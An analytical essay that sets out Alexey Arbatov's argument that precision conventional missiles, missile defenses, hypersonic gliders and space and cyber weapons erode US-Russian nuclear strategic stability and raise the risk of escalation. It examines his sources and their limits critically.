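# Alexey Arbatov on how new military technologies weaken strategic stability between Russia and the United States

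## What Arbatov means by strategic stability

Strategic stability is a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States spent half a century negotiating treaties to maintain this stability between them, and the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. Alexey Arbatov, a Russian scholar of nuclear strategy, has argued since the early 2010s that newer military technologies are weakening it. The technologies he discusses are precise conventional missiles, hypersonic weapons, missile defenses, space and cyber weapons and, more briefly, artificial intelligence. His argument depends on a fairly exact definition of stability and a way to measure it.

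Arbatov has headed the Center for International Security at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow, since 1994. According to *Arbatov, Alexey G*, a profile by the Russian think tank PIR Center, he chose his field as a first-year student after reading Henry Kissinger on nuclear weapons. He advised the Soviet delegation at the Geneva talks that produced START I, the 1991 treaty that first made deep cuts in long-range nuclear arms. From 1994 to 2003 he represented the Yabloko party in the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, and he was deputy chairman of its defense committee from 1995. He also wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute that published his *Gambit or Endgame?* (2011), and for its branch, the Carnegie Moscow Center. NTI, an American nonproliferation group, lists him as a member of the Russian foreign minister's scientific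 advisory council. Because he helped make some of the history he interprets, he knows it firsthand but also has a stake in it.

### Deterrence and the disarming strike

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear retaliation. The idea came later than the weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, Arbatov (2019) recounts that American planners at first treated the bomb as a stronger means of fighting a war. Their first integrated war plan would have sent 1,850 bombers with 4,700 nuclear bombs against the Soviet Union, China and their allies soon after any armed conflict with Moscow began. The United States reconsidered this approach once Soviet bombers and missiles could reach American cities. Official Soviet ideology condemned deterrence as an imperialist doctrine, and Arbatov's *The Ideas of Academician A. D. Sakharov and Strategic Stability* (2021) credits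 the physicist Andrei Sakharov as the first person in the Soviet Union to endorse it publicly.

Deterrence can never be fully separated from war planning. In the Russian International Affairs Council's 2023 essay *Nuclear Metamorphoses*, Arbatov describes the steps planners must take to turn a deterrent threat into actual forces. They name an adversary and imagine how a war might begin. They decide how much damage that adversary would find unacceptable and list the targets they would have to hit to inflict it. Then they estimate how many of their own weapons would survive the adversary's first strike and get through its defenses.

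Stability depends on that last estimate. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. If such a strike looks feasible, each government has reason to fear it, and therefore some reason to strike first. In 1961, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin warned of "a war that both sides started" because each expected the other to attack first (quoted in *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 history of the START talks).

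Equal numbers do not remove this fear. The arms treaties of the 1970s rested on what diplomats called "equality and equal security", which in practice meant rough parity. Meanwhile, both countries were fitting several warheads to each missile. In *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, an interview for the PIR Center, Arbatov told Anufriev (2024) that, as a result, each side came to own many more warheads than the other had strategic delivery vehicles (long-range missiles on land or on submarines, and heavy bombers). This made a disarming strike conceivable even when the two sides had equal forces.

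### The Joint Statement of June 1990

On 1 June 1990, when START I was nearly complete, the Soviet Union and the United States issued a Joint Statement about the talks that would follow the treaty. Arbatov treats this short document as the one time the two countries agreed on what strategic stability is. He reads it as setting a single aim, removing incentives for a nuclear first strike, and naming three ways to achieve it.

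Strategic stability, as Arbatov uses the term, requires an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive arms. A missile defense too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a country has left after a first strike, so having one can make striking first more attractive. Stability also requires putting fewer warheads on each delivery vehicle and giving priority to highly survivable systems, those an enemy cannot destroy before they launch a retaliatory strike.

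Arbatov thinks the bargain was more revolutionary than the people who drafted it understood. Each government accepted the other's ability to retaliate as a legitimate guarantee of the other's security, and agreed not to build weapons that would remove that ability. The two governments were to limit the damage of a nuclear war by making war less likely and arsenals smaller, and no longer by planning to win the opening exchange.

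### Why warheads per vehicle matter

Suppose two countries have 1,000 delivery vehicles each, and an attacker aims two warheads at every enemy vehicle in case one fails or misses. The attacker needs 2,000 warheads. If each of its vehicles carries five, it has 5,000, so the strike uses 40% of them and leaves 3,000 to threaten the victim's cities. If each vehicle carries two, the strike uses all 2,000 of the attacker's warheads, leaving it none to fire if any of the victim's missiles survive.

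The percentages in this calculation are the same whether each side has 100 vehicles or 10,000. The result depends on how many warheads the attacker destroys for each one it uses. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy five comes out ahead, while one that uses two to destroy two at best breaks even. Reducing arsenals therefore does not by itself create stability, and Arbatov warned Anufriev that two countries could reduce their arms in a way that made a disarming strike possible where it had not been before.

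The sketch also assumes that the attacker can find every target. An attacker cannot reliably find submarines at sea or missile launchers that move along roads, which is the reason to prefer them to missiles in fixed silos. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation* (2019), Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who has worked with Arbatov for years, describes how START I applied this idea. Moscow moved a larger share of its land-based missiles onto mobile launchers, while Washington relied more on its submarines.

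### How the balance has changed since 1990

The treaties did well by these measures. Arbatov reports in his 2019 essay that permitted strategic warheads fell about sixfold and deployed delivery vehicles almost threefold from the eve of START I to New START. He has since put the cut in warheads at sevenfold. The ratio of warheads to delivery vehicles dropped from 5:1 to 2:1, and the share of highly survivable weapons in the two arsenals rose from 30–40% to 60–70%.

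Arbatov counts missiles on submarines and mobile launchers as survivable. He leaves out heavy bombers because neither side keeps them at high readiness, they take hours to arrive, and they may not get past air defenses. His percentages show how many weapons are of the survivable types, not how many would survive a surprise attack. Submarines in port count toward the 60–70%, even though Arbatov lists them among the easier targets.

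This probably explains why the nuclear exchange model he cites gives a somewhat less reassuring figure. In that model, an attack by either country destroys at most half of the other's forces and uses 20% more weapons than it hits. If each side has 1,000 weapons, again as an illustration, the attacker fires 600 to destroy 500, which leaves it with 400 and its victim with 500. The aggressor has mostly disarmed itself, as Arbatov puts it, and the country under attack can still strike back with the larger force.

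Arbatov takes the model from Dvorkin's chapter on reducing offensive weapons in *A Polycentric Nuclear World*, a 2017 volume the two men edited for the Carnegie Moscow Center. He reports its results in his essay, saying only that they hold "under realistic conditions". He does not give the assumptions about accuracy, reliability or how many submarines are at sea, which determine how much of a force survives. The results therefore deserve less weight than the warhead ratio, which anyone can check against the treaties.

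Deterrence depends more on how many warheads would be left to retaliate with, and that margin looks wide. In a 2023 essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, Arbatov estimates that Russia would keep 700–800 warheads for a purely retaliatory strike, though he calls the estimate very crude. The United States has ten cities of more than a million people and 270 of more than 100,000. Given those numbers, it is hard to see how a first strike could appeal to an American president.

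The improvement is partly reversible. Arbatov told Anufriev that American Trident submarine missiles carry four or five warheads each but have room for eight to twelve, and that the United States could take the extra warheads out of storage within a few months. It could also put three warheads on each of 200 land-based Minuteman missiles that now carry one, and load its bombers more fully. Together these steps would raise its deployed strategic warheads from about 1,700 to 3,500. Since the number of delivery vehicles would stay much the same, the ratio of warheads to vehicles would rise from 2:1 to about 4:1, most of the way back to its level before START I. Arbatov does not believe this would enable Washington to carry out a disarming strike against Russia, but no treaty now forbids the increase.

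Arbatov (2022), in *Updating the concept of strategic stability*, argues that both governments have also chosen to build weapons that violate the 1990 principles. The American missile defense program conflicts with the agreed relationship between offense and defense. Russia's Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile, goes against both the principle of spreading warheads out and the preference for survivable systems.

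### Whether the 1990 text defines anything

Viktor Koltunov, a retired major general who was deputy head of the Russian General Staff's treaty department, denies that the Joint Statement contains a definition of strategic stability. He adds that nobody had asked the negotiators to write one. Anufriev put this objection to Arbatov in 2024.

Arbatov praised Koltunov's part in START I and conceded that the document has no cohesive definition. He called it "rather convoluted and not very clear", a compromise between two states and, apparently, between factions inside each of them. But he maintained that a careful reader can put the definition together. The statement says that the two sides will reduce their arms in a way that enhances strategic stability, and the next sentence lists what they will emphasize: removing incentives for a first strike, reducing the concentration of warheads and favoring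 survivable systems. Arbatov took the first item as the goal and the others as ways to reach it. He also included the balance of offense and defense, from an earlier passage.

Koltunov is right about the wording of the 1990 statement. The version held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990) does not define strategic stability, and it lists removing incentives alongside the other items without identifying it as their purpose. The hierarchy of one aim and three means is Arbatov's, though he has not always made this clear. The abstract of his *Global Stability in the Nuclear World* (2021) puts a one-sentence definition in quotation marks and attributes it to the 1990 statement, where those words do not appear.

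This somewhat weakens his case for the definition as a norm that both capitals once accepted and could accept again. The reasoning about incentives, which goes back to Schelling and Halperin, does not depend on a signed agreement. Most officials and analysts in Moscow also define stability as the absence of an incentive for a nuclear first strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Perspective*, although some Russian experts consider that view outdated.

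More seriously, the two governments may have meant different things by the same words. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that Washington used the language of stability to reshape the balance in its own favor. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles, compared with 24% for the United States. A rule against concentrating warheads on silo-based missiles therefore required much bigger changes from Moscow. START I halved the Soviet force of heavy SS-18 missiles, from 308 to 154. It put no comparable limit on the new Trident II submarine missile, which was hard to find and becoming accurate enough to destroy silos. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

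The criteria Arbatov uses favor weapons that can survive an attack, but they don't penalize weapons that are good at carrying one out. He seems aware of this weakness, because under the wider definition he has since proposed, weapons that threaten the other side's forces would count as destabilizing. He also knows that the principles can hurt Russia when a stronger partner applies them. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and Arbatov told Anufriev that the Americans had imposed this on a weak Russia. But some Soviet diplomats themselves wanted to move away from silo missiles, because they thought the silos were increasingly vulnerable, and a vulnerable force gives its owner a reason to fire early.

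### A steadier balance and a likelier war

Arbatov thinks the risk of nuclear war has risen even though the balance has improved this much. In 2019 he judged the danger "much greater than it was in the late 1980s", when the arsenals were several times larger. In 2023, with Russia at war in Ukraine, he wrote for the Russian International Affairs Council that nuclear war was more likely than at any time since 1945, possibly including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. These are an experienced observer's judgments, and he attaches no probabilities to them.

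Arbatov has since narrowed the claim. He told Anufriev in 2024 that nobody worried about a strategic nuclear strike, even though the confrontation was close to open conflict, and he credited the treaties with this. People worried instead about tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and which no binding treaty has ever covered.

The two halves of his view are consistent because the 1990 criteria measure only whether a deliberate, massive attack on the other side's nuclear forces would benefit the attacker. For now it would not. But Arbatov does not expect either government to choose such an attack in cold blood, and he writes that neither wants a war or has a real political motive to begin one. He points instead to 1914, when countries went to war believing that they were defending themselves, and to 1962, when leaders nearly lost control of events. A leader who thinks an attack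 is already under way, or that his forces will not last the week, is no longer asking whether a first strike would benefit him. The ratios that look reassuring also count only nuclear weapons, although a conventional cruise missile can already hit a submarine in port or an early-warning radar.

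## How conventional missiles and missile defense can lead to nuclear use

For years Russian officials have described how the United States might disarm Russia without firing a nuclear weapon. Conventional missiles would destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces, and missile defenses would intercept whatever Russia launched in reply. Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, said in 2013 that precision conventional weapons could destroy 90% of the country's strategic forces in several hours. In a 2017 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, then a fellow at the Carnegie Moscow Center, calculated that such a strike would leave Russia with 50 to 60 missiles. By Russian estimates, the United States had more than 300 interceptors at the time and would have more than 1,000 by 2020.

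This scenario depends almost entirely on the first strike destroying 90% of the missiles. If 50 to 60 survived, 300 interceptors would allow five or six shots at each. If the strike destroyed only half the force, 250 to 300 missiles would survive, and the United States would have about one shot at each. Decoys and extra warheads would reduce that further.

Arbatov does not believe that the United States could carry out such a plan, but he believes that conventional missiles can destroy some nuclear forces. He also believes that Russian leaders who fear the full plan might use nuclear weapons early to prevent it.

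### Missile defense

Arbatov (2013) reported in *Strategic Dialogue* that Russia's most competent specialists, or at least those who did not answer to military superiors, all agreed that the planned American missile defenses could not weaken Russia's deterrent as long as Russia modernized its missiles to a reasonable degree. He listed two chief missile designers and several generals, including Dvorkin. He conceded that the American program had no fixed end point, which left the longer term uncertain.

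Washington had also made concessions. In 2009 the Obama administration dropped plans for interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. In 2013 it canceled the fourth phase of its European program, which would have put a more capable interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIB, in Poland and on ships in northern waters. Moscow feared this phase most, because missiles launched from western Russia toward the United States fly over the North Atlantic. The administration cited technical reasons for the cancellation, but Arbatov thought it was clearly trying to meet Russian concerns. Moscow was still not satisfied, which he attributed more to politics than to strategy. After the mass protests of 2011–2012, Russia's rulers had concluded that close cooperation with the West would erode their political system.

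Meanwhile, the two countries had failed to agree on a joint missile defense. Russia had proposed that each side shoot down missiles crossing its own territory on their way to the other. Arbatov later called the idea premature and "in a sense even utopian". A country that relies on another to protect millions of its citizens needs the closest kind of alliance, and Russia and the United States were worried about different missiles. The United States was thinking of Iran and North Korea, while Russia had expressed concern about Britain, France, Israel and Pakistan. Nobody explained whether Russia would shoot down Chinese missiles bound for America. The two countries still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other, and their early-warning systems existed mainly to detect each other's launches.

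By 2013 Moscow had another reason to lose interest, because it was spending 3.4 trillion rubles, about a fifth of its armaments program, on its own air and missile defenses and would not have welcomed limits on them. Yet Putin had called missile defense "very expensive and as yet not very effective". Arbatov inferred that Russia's leaders must have been building these systems to stop something other than nuclear ballistic missiles, most likely American conventional missiles. He concluded that they now saw those missiles as the main high-technology threat.

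Arbatov still held a moderate view of missile defense in 2024. He told Anufriev that the record had been "more contradictory" since 2002, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting such defenses. But he also said the United States had fewer strategic interceptors than the treaty had allowed. The Russian count of more than 300 does not contradict this, because it includes interceptors for shorter-range missiles.

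In January 2025 President Trump ordered a layered missile defense of the whole United States, soon named the Golden Dome. According to *Golden Dome for America*, a survey of Russian and Chinese reactions by the American think tank CSIS, existing homeland defenses are meant for "rogue states" such as North Korea, while the new program also covers attacks by near-peer powers. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *Nuclear Boomerang* (2025), Arbatov describes a first stage that improves the existing system in Alaska and California. A later stage would put thousands of small satellites into orbits 300 to 600 km up, where they would use artificial intelligence to find and intercept missiles on their own. He thinks the project "does not look realistic yet" but could seriously complicate arms talks with Russia and eventually China.

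A. Antonov is more pessimistic in *The Dome* (2026), an article in the journal of Arbatov's institute. Antonov also doubts that the United States can build the whole program, but thinks that even part of it could undermine nuclear deterrence. Arbatov's older reasoning holds as long as Russia can launch hundreds of missiles with several warheads each. It would weaken if satellites could hit missiles in the first minutes of flight, before they release their warheads. Russia may respond before it knows whether satellites can do this. Stefanovich observes in *The Indispensable Link* that a perceived imbalance between offense and defense has often driven arms races much more than the adversaries' real capabilities.

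### Which nuclear forces conventional missiles can destroy

Arbatov uses the term precision conventional weapon for a non-nuclear missile that can fly more than 500 km and is accurate enough to destroy some targets that once required a nuclear warhead. In his 2019 essay, he has "no doubt" that existing cruise missiles can destroy unhardened nuclear targets. He lists air and missile defense radars, submarines in port, bombers at base, the light shelters that house mobile missiles, forward warhead depots and the stations that control spacecraft. He is much less sure that these missiles can destroy missile silos, buried command posts or mobile launchers on the road.

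In 2013 Arbatov counted about 3,000 American Tomahawk cruise missiles on ships and submarines, with ranges up to 1,800 km, and about 500 air-launched cruise missiles with a range of 1,500 km. The 2017 chapter cites unconfirmed reports that the Tomahawk force could reach 6,300 by 2020. These missiles need two to two and a half hours to reach their targets even from forward positions, and Arbatov expected a whole attack to last many hours or even days, whereas a nuclear ballistic missile attack would take 20 to 40 minutes. The next generation of conventional weapons, including hypersonic gliders, should be able to travel more than 5,500 km in an hour or less.

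The Carnegie Endowment chapter reports calculations by three Russian military experts, Dmitry Akhmerov, Yevgeny Akhmerov and Marat Valeev, of how many cruise missiles an attack on silos would require. If half of an attacker's missiles land within 5 meters of the aim point, it takes 14 to be 95% certain of hitting one silo, or 35 if half land within 8 meters. Russia has about 90 silos around Tatishchevo, within reach of missiles fired from the Black Sea. With 8-meter accuracy, an attacker would need 3,150 missiles for that area alone, roughly the entire stock of Tomahawks that Arbatov counted in 2013. Many of Russia's other missile fields lie beyond the range of sea-launched cruise missiles.

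These numbers depend heavily on accuracy. A missile accurate to 5 meters has about a 19% chance of success, and one accurate to 8 meters has about an 8% chance. The number of missiles needed grows roughly with the square of the miss distance. If that pattern held down to 2.5 meters, an attacker would need about four missiles per silo, or 360 for Tatishchevo. Much of the silos' safety from conventional attack therefore depends on a few meters of error, which engineers may be able to eliminate.

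But better accuracy would not solve the attacker's other problems. The United States would have to strike several hundred targets across Russia almost simultaneously, assess the damage and attack again where it had missed. Russia could jam the missiles' guidance. It would also probably notice the long preparations in time to put its forces on alert, and it could launch some of its nuclear missiles during the attack. Dvorkin makes the same case in a Carnegie Endowment paper first published in Russian in 2018. He too relies on calculations by three Russian experts, apparently the same ones, so his paper adds little independent support for the numbers.

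Arbatov and Dvorkin agree that a conventional disarming strike would fail. But conventional strikes could still destroy much of Russia's bomber force on the ground and several submarines in harbor, even if the attacker did not intend to disarm Russia.

### Why "conventional deterrence" may lower the nuclear threshold

Conventional deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with non-nuclear weapons. The United States has long endorsed the idea in its documents, and Russia added it to its military doctrine in 2014. Sergei Shoigu, then defense minister, announced plans to quadruple the combat capabilities of Russia's strategic non-nuclear forces by 2021. The appeal is that good conventional missiles give a government an option short of nuclear weapons, which ought to raise its nuclear threshold, the point at which it would use nuclear weapons.

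Arbatov thinks the missiles that let a country fight without nuclear weapons can also lead to nuclear use. Even in a regional war, they can reach the other side's radars, submarines and bombers. Many can also carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the country under attack cannot know which one is coming until it explodes. His examples of such dual-use systems are Russia's Kalibr and Iskander missiles, the American Tomahawk, and bombers and strike aircraft on both sides. The Tomahawk is a weaker example because the United States decided in 2010 to withdraw its nuclear version, although in 2018 it announced plans to put nuclear cruise missiles back on submarines.

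Arbatov could have made this argument more exact. Conventional missiles may well raise the threshold for using nuclear weapons for the country that fires them, because it has another option. But they lower the threshold for the country under attack, which sees its nuclear forces in danger and may not know whether the incoming warheads are nuclear. The overall risk rises only if the second effect is larger, and Arbatov offers reasoning but no cases that would help compare the two.

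Russia's leaders have made the problem worse by exaggerating what the weapons can do. Putin wrote that they would be as effective as nuclear arms but "more 'acceptable'" politically. Arbatov replied in 2013 that they would never be even remotely as destructive against hardened targets or cities. A leader who believes Putin may think he can use such missiles freely, or may expect an enemy to.

The war in Ukraine gives some reason to be cautious about Arbatov's claim. In his 2025 essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, he notes that the gains from arms control, including a lower risk of nuclear use, had survived more than three years of intense fighting in Europe. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and the war that worries Arbatov most, a direct one between Russia and the United States, has not happened.

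### From a local clash to a nuclear strike

The 2017 chapter describes how such a war might turn nuclear through entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces and command systems. In its scenario, the war begins with a local clash between Russia and NATO, perhaps in Eastern Europe or the Arctic. Each side believes that it is defending itself and that the other is overreacting. Both have probably put their strategic forces on high alert, even though the fighting is still conventional.

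NATO then attacks airfields and ports to stop the aircraft and ships fighting against it. Russia keeps its strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as its ordinary naval vessels and aircraft, so missiles aimed at a warship might also sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Arbatov and his co-authors say that Russia arranged its bases this way for economic and administrative reasons, not to shield its conventional forces behind nuclear ones. Its tactical nuclear weapons are even more exposed because they share bases and launchers with conventional forces. The chapter describes accidental attacks on them as part of the most likely form of entanglement.

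Russian commanders could protect their remaining forces by sending submarines to sea and bombers into the air. These sensible precautions make a disarming strike harder, but they also put nuclear weapons in the middle of the fighting. A Russian bomber on patrol might carry conventional missiles for the battle or nuclear ones moved off a vulnerable airfield. A NATO pilot who shot it down might destroy nuclear weapons without knowing it.

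In Moscow, these losses could look like the start of the disarming strike that officials had been predicting for years. Replying with a massive nuclear attack would bring massive American retaliation, so Russian leaders may doubt that threatening one would deter a conventional attack. The Carnegie Endowment chapter suggests that this doubt may explain why they fear missiles that could not disarm them. This doubt also makes a smaller nuclear strike more tempting. Moscow might order one after conventional weapons had hit its nuclear forces, or sooner, against the airfields and naval bases of the American forces it believed were attacking.

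Some Russian specialists have defended this option openly. Sergei Sukhanov, who headed the design of strategic defense systems at the Vympel Corporation, argued in 2010 that Russia could not shoot down a large air and missile attack. He proposed deterring such an attack with a nuclear operation on a scale that would "avoid escalation" but make the enemy stop. In 2016 the three experts who had shown how hard it would be to destroy Russian silos described a limited first nuclear strike, meant "not to embitter, but to sober the aggressor".

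Even a thin missile defense might stop the few missiles that Russia would fire in a limited strike. Russian planners would therefore have a reason to blind the defense first by attacking radars or early-warning satellites, which would make the limited strike look like the start of a much larger one. The chapter warns that the United States might respond with a large-scale nuclear attack rather than the small-scale response Moscow would be counting on.

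Russia's loud complaints about the threat of a conventional disarming strike also create a danger. Arbatov and his co-authors note that American officials might take them as a sign that Moscow would not use nuclear weapons to stop such a strike, and might then feel freer to begin the air campaign that Russia fears.

The chapter gives no probability for any of these steps, and it bases the later ones more on the writings of military specialists than on official policy. Russian doctrine permits nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that threatens "the state's existence", but it doesn't define such a threat or specify how large the response would be.

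James Acton, an American who co-directed Carnegie's nuclear policy program, edited and wrote the conclusion to *Entanglement* by Acton, Arbatov and colleagues (2017), the volume containing the chapter. He largely accepts the Russian authors' account and adds that leaders' confidence in their own control makes accidents more likely, because leaders who think escalation is always deliberate take fewer precautions in peacetime and assume the worst of ambiguous events in wartime. Arbatov had made a similar point in *The Hidden Side of the U.S.-Russian Strategic Confrontation* (2016), writing that Moscow had never recognized that its own nuclear posture could make war more likely in a crisis.

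Acton disagrees with the Russian authors mainly about what to do first. They propose agreements between the two governments. He considers several of these worth studying but thinks relations are too poor to start there. He would have each government act alone, by teaching its senior decision-makers about accidental escalation and weighing the risk when it buys weapons and draws up war plans. Governments could do this immediately and would lose nothing by it. But he admits that revised war plans would have to stay secret. If Russian fear of American intentions is a large part of the problem, restraint that Moscow cannot see will do little to reduce that fear.

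Dvorkin's 2018 paper addresses that fear more directly, arguing that Russian officials have exaggerated the threat from both missile defense and a conventional disarming strike. Russia's missiles carry effective aids for getting past defenses, and he expects most of its mobile land-based missiles to survive any first American attack, even a nuclear one. A leader who believed this could lose several submarines and a bomber base without feeling he had to launch Russia's remaining nuclear weapons.

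This does not contradict the chapter, which Dvorkin helped to write. Even if an attack could not disarm Russia, fear of one could lead its leaders to act early, and correcting their estimate of the threat would make war less likely. Persuading them will not be easy, because officials responsible for defense have to plan for the worst case. The generals and arms companies that lobbied for a fifth of the armaments program also have a financial interest in the threat appearing large.

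## How hypersonic, space, cyber and AI systems strain early warning and command

A country under nuclear attack can retaliate with whatever survives, or it can fire while the incoming warheads are still in flight, which strategists call launch on warning. Launch on warning lets the country use missiles that the attack would have destroyed, but its leaders have to decide on sensor data alone. Dvorkin (2015) saw no reason to think that nuclear planners had dropped the option since the Cold War, and he urged the Russian and American presidents to give it up.

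Arbatov thinks that launch on warning already carries a real risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and that newer weapons add to it by leaving leaders with less time or worse information.

### From a satellite signal to a launch order

Vladimir Putin described Russia's warning system in October 2018, in remarks that Arbatov quotes. The system detects the launch of a strategic missile and the area it came from, then tracks the missile and works out where the warhead will land. Once Russia's leaders know for certain that the country is under attack, which Putin said takes a few seconds, they order a counterstrike.

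Early-warning satellites can detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, but that does not show where the missile is going. Ground-based radars detect the missile later, once it rises above their horizon. After the engines burn out, a ballistic warhead coasts along a path largely determined by gravity, so a radar that has tracked it briefly can predict where it will land. The radars also provide a check on the satellites, because the two kinds of sensor are unlikely to have the same fault at the same time.

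Russia would have little need for launch on warning if all its missiles were hard to find. Arbatov told Anufriev that missile silos became vulnerable in the 1980s, when both sides deployed warheads powerful and accurate enough to destroy them. Since then, a government has been able to count on using its silo missiles only if it strikes first or launches on warning. He said that striking first contradicts the basis of Russia's deterrence policy.

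Submarines at sea, mobile launchers in the field and bombers in the air could retaliate later, but Arbatov infers that Russian planners expect this retaliation to do too little damage. Russian doctrine calls for inflicting an "assigned level of damage" on an aggressor. He takes this to require the heaviest silo missiles, the SS-18 and its successor Sarmat, which cannot be made mobile. The hardness of the silos and the flight time of the incoming warheads would then determine a decision "to end the world".

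Arbatov's estimate of how many Russian warheads would be left for retaliation suggests that Russia does not need to accept this risk. He also doubts that Putin's description covers all of Russia's strategic forces. If it did, he points out, Russia would have had little reason to spend so much on submarines and mobile missiles designed to fire after an attack.

### Whether Russia waits for the first explosions

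Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, has argued that Soviet practice was more cautious than launch on warning. Anufriev put this argument to Arbatov in 2024. Podvig relies on Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet arms industry and said that some enemy warheads had to reach Soviet territory before the Soviet Union would launch its missiles. The satellites and radars were meant to give leaders time to bring the missile forces to full readiness. Anufriev suggested that Putin's remarks showed the concept had since changed.

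Arbatov said that geography explains the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which he translated as "launch under attack". If an enemy fired all its missiles at once, they would reach Russia's northern bases first, and Russia might not have time to launch everything before they exploded. Some Russian missiles would leave before the first explosions and some during the attack. The submarines, mobile missiles and any bombers that had taken off in time would then carry out a purely retaliatory strike.

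This explains the name, but it does not answer Podvig. He holds that Russia would launch only after nuclear explosions, while Arbatov holds that explosions may happen before the launch is complete. The difference matters because a faulty satellite or a hacker cannot fake a nuclear explosion. If Russia still waits for one, a false alarm would put its forces on high alert but would not by itself start a war. In his remarks, Putin did not mention waiting for explosions, which favors Arbatov's reading but does not prove it.

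Even the more cautious practice left little room for error. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union at its peak kept thousands of nuclear warheads on alert.

### Gliders and the loss of radar confirmation

A ballistic missile launches a hypersonic glider, which then separates and maneuvers through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The glider flies much lower than a ballistic warhead, so the curve of the Earth hides it from radars for longer. By simple geometry, a radar at sea level could detect a warhead 1,000 km up from about 3,700 km away, but a glider 50 km up from only about 800 km. At 5 km per second, the glider would travel those 800 km in less than three minutes. Even after detecting it, radar operators could not be sure of the glider's target, because it can turn.

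In March 2019, Arbatov argued that radars would not be able to determine a hypersonic weapon's path and target in time. Leaders committed to launch on warning would have to order a strike as soon as satellites signaled a launch, and satellites sometimes give false alarms.

The best-known case occurred in 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgment. An officer in his position today could wait for the radars to confirm or refute the report, unless he thought the attack might consist of hypersonic gliders.

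That last condition limits the argument. An attacker would need many warheads to destroy hundreds of silos and mobile launchers, and the radars will detect them as long as most travel on ordinary ballistic missiles. The American gliders Arbatov mentions are also part of a conventional program. A few of them could do more harm at the start of an attack by destroying the radars or a command post, which would leave Russian leaders unable to tell what was coming next.

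Arbatov sounded less certain seven months later. In *A New Era of Arms Control* (2019), he called gliders the subject of "the biggest hype" and wrote that nobody fully knew their strategic significance.

Gliders can also strengthen stability. According to PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter from late 2025, hypersonic weapons make it easier to attack an enemy's nuclear forces but also help a retaliatory strike get past missile defenses. A country that trusted its gliders to get through might manage with fewer warheads. Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at the center Arbatov heads, judges in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025) that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilizing than not. He adds that the United States may eventually have many more of these weapons than Russia.

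Arbatov believes Russia's existing missiles can already get past American defenses, so gliders probably add little at present. Russia's Avangard glider is launched on silo-based missiles, the SS-19 and eventually the Sarmat. Russia would have to launch it before an attack destroyed the silo, so relying on it for retaliation gives Moscow another reason to launch on warning. A glider on a mobile launcher would avoid this problem.

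### Attacks on satellites, radars and networks

According to Arbatov's March 2019 essay, space and cyber weapons could disable the warning system's sensors or trigger a false alarm. He also warns that as more countries put nuclear missiles on submarines, one of them could fire from underwater without revealing its identity, perhaps to provoke a war between two others.

The United States, Russia, China and India have all tested anti-satellite weapons, using missiles, lasers or electronic warfare. Some of these methods leave no wreckage, and Stefanovich notes that electromagnetic pulses, directed energy and malicious software can disable a satellite's sensors or communications temporarily. A government that loses contact with a warning satellite during a crisis may not know whether the cause is a technical fault or the start of an attack. Stefanovich also points out that engineers originally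 designed nuclear command systems without space infrastructure. He adds that malicious software may be within reach of non-state groups. A state could exploit this to hide its own part in an attack.

The PIR Center chapter reports that Ukrainian drones have struck Russian early-warning radars and heavy bombers. These attacks damaged part of Russia's system for detecting a nuclear strike, yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The chapter concludes that escalation is not automatic. But Moscow had no reason to see the Ukrainian attacks as the start of a disarming strike, as it might if American missiles hit the same radars during a war with NATO.

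In *A New Era of Arms Control*, Arbatov qualifies his warning about cyber attack, which he thinks might disrupt a disarming strike more than it would disrupt retaliation, because retaliation requires much less coordination. If an attacker's communications fail halfway through a disarming strike, many of the victim's missiles will survive. But a cyber attack on warning satellites could make a first strike more effective by delaying the response. Arbatov does not say which effect is larger.

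This is a good reason to doubt that cyber weapons make a deliberate first strike attractive, but it is less reassuring about accidents. To spoil an attack this way, a country would probably have to penetrate the other side's command networks in advance. If the other side discovered the intrusion during a crisis, it could easily conclude that someone was preparing to disable its ability to retaliate.

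### Missiles that leave no time to decide

Until 2019 the INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. As the treaty was collapsing, Arbatov warned that new American missiles in Europe or Asia could arrive too quickly, or fly too low, for launch on warning to work. The Soviet leadership had faced a similar problem in 1983, when the United States was deploying Pershing II missiles in Europe. Arbatov told Anufriev that the Pershings' short flight time "frightened everyone".

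In a November 2018 interview with the Russian weekly *Zvezda*, Colonel General Viktor Esin said that if the Americans began deploying missiles in Europe, Russia would have to abandon launch on warning and "move to a doctrine of preemptive strike". Arbatov cites this as a serious warning from an authoritative commander, though it was not official policy. Esin spoke shortly after Washington announced its plan to leave the treaty, and he may have hoped to discourage a deployment.

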